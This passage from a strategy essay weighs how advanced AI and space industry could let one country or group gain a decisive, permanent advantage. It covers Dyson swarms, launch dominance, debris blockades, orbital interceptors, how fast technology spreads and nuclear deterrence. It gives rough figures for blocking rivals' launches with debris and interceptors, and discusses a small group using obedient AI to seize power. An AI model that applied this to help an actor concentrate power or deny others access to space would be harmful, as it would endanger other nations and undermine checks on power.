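If industry on Earth doubles as quickly as industry in space, the leader loses nothing by starting late, because its output grows as fast as the amount it must spend. A first-mover advantage appears only where space industry grows faster. Stone suggested to Davidson that an early start in space might bring a long-run advantage because growth on Earth would reach a limit or fall behind. His argument is therefore weakest during an industrial boom on Earth and strengthens as the boom approaches the limits on energy and heat. Even then, a leader that noticed in time could spend the required 6.4% of a year's output.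 The weaker country would succeed only if the leader failed to notice or could not make and launch enough collectors quickly.

Stone replied that a weaker country would not sit idle while others grew. It would shift its effort from growth on Earth to power generation in space, and he listed four circumstances in which it might get away with this:

- It already has mines and factories in space, so it can expand quickly.
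- Other countries are fighting for survival and have nothing to spare for long-term projects.
- It invests so much that others would not consider matching it, given the cost to their economies and security at home.
- It builds slowly and secretly with existing space assets until growth takes off.

Stone illustrates the advantage of existing mines with a hypothetical company. Advanced AI arrives in 2030 and speeds up robotics, and a couple of firms come to dominate asteroid mining under the permissive rules of the Artemis Accords. One of them starts turning its ore into solar collectors about five years before everyone else, and nobody catches up. The company could also point to precedents, because space agencies have brought asteroid material home and kept it, and a NASA probe already collects energy in orbit around the Sun.

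Secrecy is the least convincing of the four. Stone points out that thin collectors would be almost invisible from Earth if they were edge-on to it, and that a builder could describe them as power supplies for an ordinary mine. He still puts the chance of hiding such a project at only about 20%, and even then not for long. David T, another commenter, thought even this was too high, because most of the necessary technology does not exist, the groups working on it are separate and short of money, and developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could keep secret.

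Stone also argued that all the economic power on Earth could not compete with a swarm. That is probably true of a finished swarm, or even a small part of one, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's point about who would build it. A country with ten times the output can usually afford to start first. Stone's better argument is that the strongest countries might be fighting each other. A government that expected to lose a war within two years might well neglect a project whose benefits were ten years away, while a neutral country might not.

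Stone then conceded that a huge lead in intelligence on Earth could beat a Dyson swarm. If he controlled a swarm with AI of about human ability and a superintelligence existed on Earth, he wrote, "I would be scared", although Earth's economic power alone would not worry him. Forethought thinks the most plausible route to date A runs through superintelligence. The dominant actor would then have the kind of lead that Stone thinks a swarm might not overcome, and the weaker country's route through space would be largely closed. Stone's argument is stronger if several powers have equally good AI and differ only in the size of their economies, or if training superintelligence takes more energy than Earth can supply. Stone raises the second possibility himself, and it would make a swarm a way to get the intelligence lead as well.

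### Making a lead permanent

Davidson makes a more modest case for space, the "Grabbing New Resources Argument", in the same Forethought post as his argument about growth. A country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms to take resources that nobody yet owns. He mentions the high seas and patents, but solar energy beyond Earth is by far the largest of these resources.

In Davidson's example, the United States is far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output. If it stays on Earth, it eventually reaches the limits of technology, and other countries catch up by copying. Its share of output would then depend less on knowledge and more on the land, sunlight and materials within its reach, and its own territory has little of these. If it instead takes 90% of the Solar System's resources while it is ahead, copying would no longer help the others much, because even once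 every country had the same machines, the United States would have nine times as much sunlight and metal for its machines to use as all the others combined.

The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that space can make a lead permanent, even if no country cheats or moves first and each takes space resources in exact proportion to its output. A 90/10 division of output that might otherwise have faded within decades becomes a 90/10 division of the Solar System. The weaker countries would not be poor, since a tenth of the Sun's output is more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but they would have no obvious way to change the ratio.

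The other claim is that space can create a lead, which for Davidson depends on a winner-takes-all dynamic. He asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 99% of the Solar System's energy, but leaves the answer open. One might expect it to get only 60%, especially if other countries saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But the leading country might persuade the others that it would respect their sovereignty, and they might then not resist.

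Stone's growth figures show how such a dynamic could work without any fighting. Suppose that countries invest in space in proportion to their output and that every array doubles every eight months. Once all of them have started, their shares stay constant until sunlight or material runs out, so a country that starts early keeps its lead. If the country with 60% of output begins four years before everyone else, its array is 96 times the size of all the others combined, or 99% of the total. A country with only 5% would need a head start of just under three years to match the rest of the world combined. These results assume that the others wait for years while a rival takes the Solar System. Kokotajlo objects that they would not, but a country that could shut rivals out of orbit would not need them to wait.

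Stone adds that several owners might not be able to share the Sun even if they started together, because an actor can place its collectors closer in, where they shade everyone else's. It would also need less material there, since a swarm at a tenth of the distance catches the same light with a hundredth of the area. He expects a race towards the Sun, won by whoever has the best design, that ends where collectors melt or cost too much to cool. But shading would do little harm in the early years. If one actor's collectors blocked 0.1% of the Sun's light, rivals further out would lose on average only about 0.1% of theirs. An actor would have to cover much of the Sun before it could deprive rivals of the light they need, so shading is more likely to eliminate weak rivals than to decide a close contest.

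It is also uncertain how permanent a share of the Solar System would be. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns that Dyson swarms may be impossible to maintain at sufficient scale for long periods, because the collectors need active guidance to avoid a chain of collisions and asteroids would hit some of them. David T doubted that one actor could dominate permanently, because radiation affects equipment and it is difficult to send power and data between planets. Breakdowns would weaken Davidson's claim only if rivals could occupy the empty orbits before the owner could rebuild, and an owner with most of the nearby mines and factories would have the advantage.

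If Davidson is right that a lead on Earth fades, the delay before space industry begins gives weaker countries some benefit even when they cannot negotiate. A leader that expected to reach limits on Earth would have good reason to start mining asteroids before its rivals caught up. Its rivals would want large-scale extraction to start later, so that they had more time to copy the leader's technology before anyone divided the Solar System. The delay helps them only if the leader's dominance is economic and falls short of Bostrom's standard, because a leader that met that standard could stop them from catching up.

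## The case that control of launch is the turning point

Extra time to copy a leader's technology would help weaker countries only if they could still reach space afterwards. Until machines in space can make other machines, everything that goes to the asteroids has to be launched from Earth. On a third view, the turning point is therefore in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km where most satellites fly. A country with nearly all the world's launch capacity might be able to stop others from following it into space. It could do this before it dominated Earth and before any factory was running in space, so the negotiation window could close before both date A and date B.

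The main source for this view is an interview on American dominance in launch, featuring Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, which Forethought released on 10 November 2026. According to the episode notes in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), they discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. This would be launch denial, which means preventing others from reaching orbit or leaving Earth. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

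Forethought presents the ladder as an open question. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

### How close the United States is to 99%

SpaceX carried more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit in 2025, according to *SpaceX and the economics of space* (Pethokoukis, 2026). Its share of flights is smaller. Hot Air's *At the Moment, SpaceX IS the Space Launch Industry* (2026), an opinion piece that relays an industry post, puts the worldwide total at about 270 orbital launches a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025 and will probably fly about 145 times in 2026, which would be about 54% of that total. Falcon 9 makes five of every six American launches, according to *A Plan B for space?* (Ben-Itzhak, 2026), so the American share of flights would be about 64%.

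The mass launched matters more than the number of flights for building anything in space. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, Fin Moorhouse estimates that rockets launched about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024 and that launches are growing by very roughly 30% a year. That suggests about 2,600 tonnes in 2025, of which rockets other than SpaceX's would have carried around 500. Starship should lift about 150 tonnes per flight when SpaceX recovers both of its stages.

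| Starship flights a year | Tonnes lifted | Starship's share if other rockets lift 500 tonnes | Starship's share if other rockets lift 1,500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,500 | 94% | 83% |
| 100 | 15,000 | 97% | 91% |
| 330 | 49,500 | 99% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 99.7% | 99% |

The table leaves out Falcon 9, which SpaceX plans to retire, and treats all other rockets as foreign, although some are American. On these assumptions, 99% is a reasonable projection if Starship flies almost every day, but much too high if it flies once a week.

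Starship now makes about four to six test flights a year, according to Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent*, which gives targets of 50 to 100 a year for 2027–2028 and 300 to 1,000 or more from about 2030. The rocket has made quick progress towards those targets in recent months, reaching orbit for the first time in September 2026 (Aviation Week, *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks*, 2026). On 14 November, SpaceX caught the upper stage in the arms of its launch tower after 22.5 hours in flight. Boyle (2026) describes the catch as the first of its kind in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*.

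The booster failed to return on the same flight and exploded over the Gulf, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). SpaceX has therefore not yet recovered a whole Starship from orbit, let alone reflown one within days. It also has not shown that it can refuel the ship in orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). NASA's planned Moon landings with Starship depend on refueling in orbit.

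Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that competitors are three to five years behind SpaceX on key milestones. China does not expect to fly Long March 9, its planned 150-tonne rocket, until 2030 to 2033 at the earliest. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Dreier's *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (2026) recounts how, the day after the Starship catch, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket failed to deliver 40 Amazon satellites to orbit. SpaceX therefore holds almost all of the American lead.

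### What a 99% share would and would not allow

A dominant launch provider can shut out its customers by not selling to them. SpaceX has reportedly stopped booking new commercial launches on Falcon, and Dreier thinks it would rather use Starship to deploy its own AI data centres than sell the capacity to others. Amazon has slowed its production of satellites because few of the rockets it booked years ago are ready, according to Hot Air. In Asianet Newsable's *ASTS, RKLB, LUNR, RDW Stocks Slide Overnight*, the analyst Tim Farrar doubts that SpaceX could dominate launch and still face strong competition in the businesses that depend on launch, such as satellite internet.

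The United States itself relied on Russian Soyuz craft for almost a decade after it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, paying up to $80 million a seat and roughly $4 billion in all, according to Ben-Itzhak. She now asks whether Washington would have a credible alternative if its interests conflicted with SpaceX's. If not, some of the leverage over foreign customers belongs to the company rather than the government.

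A refusal to sell launches would hurt companies and countries without their own rockets, but it would do little to China, which has its own. Long March 5 lifts about 25 tonnes to low orbit, so China could put a 1,000-tonne factory there in 40 flights. That would take five to eight years at its present rate of five to eight flights a year, or two to three years at the 15 to 20 flights a year that Fair Observer gives for the 2030s. Starship could do it in seven flights, perhaps within a month.

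China could therefore have 1% of world launch capacity and still start an industry in space. If the factory could copy itself, its first few hundred tonnes would matter far more than the thousands that followed. A 99% share would give the United States a head start, and Forethought lists several ways in which it might gain from one:

- it could take scarce orbital slots;
- it would have more chances to test designs and improve them;
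- it could gain experience with robots in space;
- it could build with material that is already in space, which no rocket would have to lift from Earth.

The last of these would eventually make the launch lead worth less. After date B, a country's share of rockets would be a poor predictor of how fast its space industry grew. Launch capacity matters most in the years just before date B. To keep a determined rival out during those years, the leader would have to stop the rival's rockets.

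### Debris as a blockade

One way to stop rockets would be to fill low orbits with debris. A fragment a few millimetres across can destroy a spacecraft, because they may collide at about 10 km per second. Moorhouse studied whether debris could trap countries on Earth, first if it were created by accident and then if it were created deliberately.

The accidental case is Kessler syndrome, a runaway cascade in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion, if countries keep breaking the rules on traffic and disposal and don't get much better at avoiding or removing debris. But he expects it to do little to stop rockets from leaving Earth, because a rocket crosses the dangerous region in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays there for years. At present, debris would destroy about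 one departing rocket in two million. In a deliberately pessimistic aftermath, about 78% of rockets would still get through, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

A country trying to block launches would use pellets about a millimetre across, the most efficient size. A rocket's chance of getting through falls very steeply as the number of pellets rises. If each rocket faced an average of ten fatal collisions on its way up, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. Moorhouse calculates that this would take 6,000 tonnes of pellets, or about 40 Starship loads.

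That figure seems to rest on a conversion error. By his formula, 100 collisions per launch would need 5.8 × 10⁸ kg of debris, which is 580,000 tonnes, not the 58,000 he gives. Ten collisions per launch would then need about 60,000 tonnes, which is four times the mass of everything now in orbit, or 400 Starship loads. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching it would cost about $60 billion.

The correction strengthens Moorhouse's conclusion that debris would probably not seal off space. His estimate already assumes the worst case, in which every pellet that hits a rocket destroys it. Engineers can fit a thin outer layer that breaks up a fragment before it reaches the wall behind, as they have on the International Space Station. Moorhouse thinks it quite feasible that this could stop 99% of dangerous fragments, which would reduce 100 expected destructive collisions to one. The debris would also fall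 back to Earth over time, so the blockader would have to replace it. After the study, he thought deliberate debris mattered much less for the long-term contest than he had before, though he still believed the world underrates it.

His objection about motive applies to any form of launch denial. Other countries would see the blockade coming and could attack the launch sites, which are hard to hide. A government strong enough to survive that reaction might do better to establish its rule on Earth directly. If so, launch denial is mostly an option for countries already close to date A, and the third view begins to resemble the first.

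Moorhouse did not examine sabotaging launch sites, intercepting rockets from the ground or attacking them from orbit. Forethought warns in the same note that these methods might be far more effective than debris.

### Interceptors in orbit

The United States already plans to put weapons in orbit that could in principle attack rockets. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a missile defence that the government now calls Golden Dome. It would include space-based interceptors, which are satellites that ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional interceptors.

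As a missile defence, the plan has serious critics. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, by Stein, Lewis and Lair, estimates that keeping one interceptor in range of each of four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors, because most satellites in low orbit are over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. Defending against missiles from China's silos would take several thousand on the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands on less generous ones. Depending on the threat, the initial cost would run from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and about a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year. Russia and China could also respond cheaply, for example by building missiles that burn for less time.

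These objections are much weaker against launch denial, because a space rocket is an easier target than a missile. The number of interceptors needed for one target falls with the square of the distance an interceptor can cover before the target's engines stop. The calculation below uses the critics' assumptions that an interceptor travels at 4 km per second and sets off after a 30-second delay.

| Target | Engines burn for | Distance covered in time | Interceptors in orbit for one to be in range |
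|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 280 km | about 1,400 |
| Chinese silo missile | 190 seconds | 640 km | about 270 |
| Rocket bound for orbit | about 500 seconds | 1,880 km | about 30 |

The figures cover latitudes up to about 43 degrees, including China's main launch sites. They are too low because they ignore the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, but the ratio between the rows is more reliable than the individual figures. Even if a country launched ten rockets at once and the defender wanted two interceptors for each, about 600 interceptors would be enough. A network far too small to stop a nuclear attack might therefore be large enough to stop a space programme. Stein and colleagues mention the related danger that a highly automated system with almost no time for decisions might shoot at peaceful space launches by mistake.

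A small network would also be easier to destroy. A country that wanted to reach space would have to defeat only those of the 600 satellites that would pass overhead during its launch. Interceptors have the advantage of falling towards their targets while ground weapons have to climb, but ground weapons can be cheaper. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than those small weapons. Russia has also deployed satellite-dazzling lasers with at least five of its mobile missile divisions, and American officials say that it is working on a nuclear weapon for low orbit.

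The larger obstacle is political, because shooting down another country's rockets in peacetime would be an attack, and a rival with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation far more damaging than the loss of a satellite network. This may be why Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shoot down rockets without using it. That ability could still influence negotiations, because rivals would have to consider what the United States might do in a crisis.

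### Data centres in orbit

Space may become important to the balance of power on Earth before anyone mines an asteroid. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, asked American regulators in early 2026 for permission to operate up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. In the right orbit, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Orbital data centres could compete with those on Earth at a launch price of roughly $100 a kilogram. Forethought estimates that Starship would reach that price if each ship and booster flew about ten times.

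The timing is very uncertain. In Forethought's slow scenario, 18 Starships make about 1,095 flights in 2031 and launch 4 gigawatts of computing, by which time data centres on the ground might have added 100 gigawatts. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Leaving aside AI that transforms the economy, Forethought expects no meaningful share of computing to be in space before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. A reader commenting on an earlier Forethought interview put the chance of launches at $100 a kilogram, or of daily Starship launches, at less than 5% by 2032. The reader wrote before Starship had reached orbit, but a successful catch is still a long way from daily flights.

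In the fast scenario, the order of the three dates would be less clear. The AI in those data centres would do research, run factories and design weapons for use on Earth, so a country's rockets could help it reach date A. But the data centres would not mark date B, because they would be made on Earth, nobody could repair them, and Forethought assumes that they would lose about 9% of their computing power each year.

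In the slow scenario, each gigawatt in orbit would take about 270 Starship flights, or around 1,600 on Long March 5. China has already run an AI model on a group of 12 satellites, but it could not follow on any scale until it had a much larger rocket. Lacking one would be a serious handicap only if electricity on the ground ran short. Forethought doubts that it will, because companies can build their own gas and solar plants at somewhat higher cost.

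Computing in orbit could also slow the spread of technology. Forethought suggests that model weights, the files that hold a trained AI system, might be harder to steal from a satellite than from a building. But satellites would be more exposed to physical attack, and a weaker country could use debris as a weapon. Debris would barely hinder a rocket leaving Earth orbit, but it could ruin the satellites that stayed. A country with most of the world's satellites, and perhaps much of its AI, in low orbit would have the most to lose, so a rival with few satellites could threaten to wreck the orbits unless it got a share of what lay beyond them. Forethought expects this leverage to grow as low orbit fills up.

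Orbital data centres would also complicate the proposed rule that takes effect when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Forethought's middle estimate of their cost is $35 billion per gigawatt over five years. At that price, about 160 gigawatts would cost 1% of present world output each year, so the rule could take effect before anyone had mined anything in space. The data centres' owners would then have reason to argue that the rule was never meant for them.

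Data centres on the ground fall under national and regional rules, but AI developers might exploit ambiguities about who has jurisdiction over computing in space. If nearly all such computing had to go up on one company's rockets, a government could limit AI by restricting launches, but only if it had authority over that company.

### Launch as a bargaining chip

According to Forethought, launch dominance could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Parrack and Davidson also asked whether the United States could use its position in space to offset faster Chinese growth on Earth once robots were building more robots. If it could, each country would have something the other lacked, since China might have the larger industry while the United States controlled access to space.

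But rockets are themselves an industrial product. Suppose that American rockets lift 100 times as much as Chinese ones, and that Chinese industry doubles every year and expands its rocket production at the same rate. China would match the original American capacity in about 6.6 years, or sooner if it devoted a larger share of its output to rockets, as a country that feared exclusion surely would. American capacity would also grow during that time, but more slowly if China were pulling ahead. China's lead on Earth would therefore become a lead in launch unless the United States first used its launch advantage to start a self-copying industry in space or to keep Chinese rockets on the ground.

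If both governments understood this, they would have reasons to trade concessions. The United States could offer to limit its interceptors and promise not to interfere with Chinese launches. China could offer to limit its industrial or military expansion, or agree to divide space resources in fixed shares while it still had few rockets. They could bargain without starting a race for the asteroids, since the terms would depend on what each expected to happen in such a race. Whether either would keep its promises after becoming the stronger side is a separate problem.

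The two leads would probably not peak at the same time. If Starship flies often by 2028 and Long March 9 arrives between 2030 and 2033, the American launch lead would be greatest for only a few years around 2030. Washington would get the best terms for its launch lead in those years, but might also see the least need to bargain. China would have good reason to wait, unless it feared that interceptors would be in place before Long March 9 could fly.

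## Whether rivals could stop an Earth lead from becoming decisive

If a Chinese government waited for its own large rocket, it would be assuming that the United States could not win on Earth in the meantime. The view that dominance on Earth would end the chance to negotiate over space rests on the opposite assumption, and it fails if rivals can keep an Earth lead from becoming decisive. They might copy the leader's technology so quickly that its lead never grows large enough, or they might make it too dangerous for the leader to use its lead.

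### How a leader's technology would spread

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument about growth is that rivals can copy the leader. A country behind the frontier can copy discoveries instead of making them, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on the training methods of American companies. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made its o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a chip or a robot can take it apart.

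Davidson's example of a German factory adds a reason that has nothing to do with theft. AI supplies thinking, but production also needs machines, materials and hands, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems would therefore instruct workers in Germany on how to use their existing factories to build better robots. An American company with a monopoly on the best AI could charge enough to keep most of the gains, while competition among several companies might leave most of them to the German firms. In both cases the robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. Davidson expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to take place outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead.

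A country can have factories on its soil without controlling them. Davidson asks whether American companies might buy up most of the world's machinery over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy anything. European empires built mines and railways across Africa and Asia, and the people living nearby gained little power from them. A German government could tax or seize the robots, but only if it could withstand the reaction of the country whose companies owned them. The example therefore shows that technology would spread widely by default, but not that this would protect Germany from a leader prepared to use force.

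To stop the spread, a government would have to forbid sales that its own companies wanted to make. Suppose the leader produces 60 units of output and everyone else 40, and a set of sales would add 6 units to the leader's output and 12 to the others'. The leader would be richer, but its share of total output would fall from 60% to 56%. A government would block the sales only if it wanted dominance more than prosperity. Blocking them would reduce the income of American AI companies and might hand their customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would object to shutting out fellow democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included. In the Forethought post, Davidson nonetheless describes two cases in which someone might make the concerted effort he considers necessary.

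In one case, the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries for reasons of ideology or security. They have already begun with export controls on AI chips, which they could extend to the most capable AI. A bloc led by China could do the same if China took the lead. The US-led bloc would largely avoid the problem of the German factory because Germany would be a member, but every member would have to police its own companies.

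In the other case, a small group seizes power in the leading country. AI systems that obeyed the group could run the government and much of the economy, so the group would not need the cooperation of the officials and executives who now resist such policies. It could refuse any trade that helped others catch up. This would solve the coordination problem, but it requires a successful coup as well as a lead in AI, so the bloc seems more likely.

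### Whether copying could keep up

Even without any such effort, the leader's progress might become too fast to copy. Engineers need months to take a product apart, work out how it was made and set up production. If one country's research ran at a hundred times the normal pace and its rivals had only human engineers, then in the year they took to copy a product, the leader would make what is now a century's worth of progress.

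Leaks and spying might also dwindle once AI systems did the research. Few people would know the important secrets, so a foreign intelligence service would have few employees to recruit and no human research staff to infiltrate. A developer could probably monitor its AI systems more closely than a company can monitor thousands of people. Those systems might also defend its networks better than a rival's could attack them.

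But spying may account for only a small part of the spread. Companies reveal a lot through the products they sell and the results they publish, and a rival with good AI would copy these faster too. If the rival's AI made copying 20 times faster, the year's work would take about 18 days. In that time the leader, moving at a hundred times the normal pace, would advance by five years of ordinary research instead of a century. The argument about leaks therefore depends on how far behind the rival's AI would be.

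Progress in AI software also has to slow down at some point, and the followers would then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If factories still needed many more years to multiply, as they would at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the followers would have time to recover. But if industry grew explosively while the software was still improving, the leader might own most of the world's useful machinery before the followers caught up.

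### How large a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate from military history how large a lead would be decisive. He assumed that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that margin over the entire world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.

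He reasoned that if thirty years was enough then, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough in a transition 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in a gradual transition.

The historical step in Kokotajlo's argument is weaker than he allowed, since an army of 1939 needed fuel, steel and spare parts in quantities that the industry of 1910 might not have supplied. He did address the objection that no country pulled thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo answered that a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project,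 which built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own.

He then described a case where the leading companies stop publishing and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so his figures appear to be three times too high. Six months would equal thirty years only if progress ran at 60 times the old pace.

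Kokotajlo later described a more serious mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021); DSA means decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea lead shrinks to about four months.

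He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The two blocs in the growth example, one always five years behind the other, were like these cars because they exchanged nothing. If a strong wind blowing on both cars supplied nine-tenths of their acceleration, the gap in seconds would shrink a lot. The wind stands for public research, which speeds up both leader and follower.

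His correction implies that, however fast progress is, the leader needs about thirty years' worth of ordinary research that nobody else has. Suppose the leader starts three years ahead, the world then makes a century's worth of progress, and everyone else publishes everything.

| Leader's share of all discoveries, kept secret | Leader's final advantage, in years of ordinary research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
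| 20% | 23 |
| 30% | 33 |

These figures are illustrative, but they agree with Kokotajlo's revised guess that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. If the leader made 30% of the discoveries and its closest rival made 20%, however, and both kept theirs secret, the leader's advantage over that rival would be only 13 years.

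Kokotajlo accepted that a strong automatic force works against dominance when research is spread across many projects, but he still thought dominance was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of a gradual transition Kokotajlo had started from, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might instead gain control of its own government, by lobbying and other means. For date A, the correction makes a lone company less likely to win, but it matters less for a country that does a large part of the world's research and can keep the results at home.

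### How long leads last today

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and no later model has led for even a third as long. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks.

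Followers also catch up quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The lag also varies by field. In hacking, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

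The closest example of a lead between countries is the gap between American and Chinese AI models. The United States has produced every model at the frontier since 2023, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is thirty years, so a lead of months would meet it only if research became extremely fast.

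| Lead | Equivalent if research runs at 10 times its old pace | Equivalent at 100 times | Pace at which the lead equals thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 33 years | 90 times |
| 7 months | 6 years | 58 years | 51 times |
| 14 months | 12 years | 117 years | 26 times |

At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and his co-author describe, none of these leads comes close to thirty years. At a hundredfold pace, all of them would exceed thirty years if the leader stayed the same number of months ahead while everything accelerated, but Kokotajlo's correction makes that doubtful.

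Leads between models are also weak evidence about leads between states. The 17 changes at the top were American companies overtaking one another. A test score measures what a model can do when someone asks it a question. Besides a capable model, a government needs the data centres to run millions of copies, the factories to build what they design, and armed forces that can use the result. China could download the best open model in a day and still lack the chips to run it on the same scale as the United States.

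The published gaps may also be too small. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best systems. Most importantly, all these figures come from years in which companies sold access to their models and humans did most of the research. They reflect how fast technology spreads when hardly anyone tries to stop it, whereas a government determined to dominate would try to stop it.

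### Coalitions and the fear of being next

Countries that could not copy the leader might combine against it by pooling their own discoveries and shutting it out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more than an economy does on a few talented people working closely together. He added that a successful coalition would itself be able to dominate the world. A coalition could therefore stop one country from reaching date A but reach it itself, which would do little to help other countries.

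Essential suppliers could resist with less coordination. A company such as ASML, whose machines the leader would need to make its chips, could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the second-best AI developer. A threat to wait seven months might be credible, but not if the leader could set its rivals back for years by sabotage or reinvent the machines before the second developer was ready.

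A bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else could also split from within. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, with the smallest possible majority each time, only two people would be left after seven rounds. Someone who foresaw this, and had no reason to expect to be one of the two, would be giving up a secure 1% of the economy for a 2% chance of half of it. Most people would decline, so the first 51 might never form their bloc.

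The danger is realistic for the American-led bloc, whose members produce 50.5% of world output by Davidson's figures, with the United States accounting for about half of that. Once the bloc had left the rest of the world behind, the United States and Australia together would have more than half of the bloc's output and could shut out the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada. These countries would have the most influence at the beginning, when the bloc still needed all of them to keep its majority.

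Davidson gives four reasons why the objection might fail. The members might accept the risk, as the leaders of a coup do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could later use to exclude the rest. They might use AI to make binding promises. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the shared ideology and the single government the most convincing. The single government is clearly a strong reason, since regions of the United States can't set their own trade policy. Ideology is less reliable, because allies that agreed about democracy have often disagreed about trade, and a group that took power in a coup would not feel bound by it.

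### Attacking before it is too late

A rival that expected to lose all its leverage would have a reason to act early. Suppose it could win 35 of 100 units in a war now, with losses equivalent to 15, and expects to end up with 2 if it waits. War would leave it with 20, so it would do better to attack. The calculation changes if the leader has nuclear weapons, because war could then destroy the rival. Sabotage of data centres and attacks on computer networks would be more likely than an invasion.

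A rival would also have to see the danger in time. New factories and power plants are visible from orbit, and an economy that doubled every year would alarm its neighbours long before it produced 90% of world output. Rivals might miss an advance in AI research, because the only sign of it might be better software in a few buildings. Preventive attack is therefore more likely to prevent dominance through economic growth than dominance through a sudden advance in weapons or AI.

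### Nuclear deterrence

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, regard nuclear deterrence as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never entered into total war. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. A country with this capability may be able to resist a rival with a far stronger economy. To reach date A in Bostrom's sense, a leader would have to take this capability away from every nuclear rival.

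In an interview recorded in November 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours on 10 March 2026, Luisa Rodriguez discussed whether AI could let a country attack a rival without suffering retaliation. Her guests were Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Lalwani said an attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks its leaders would use to order retaliation, or build defences to stop the rival's missiles.

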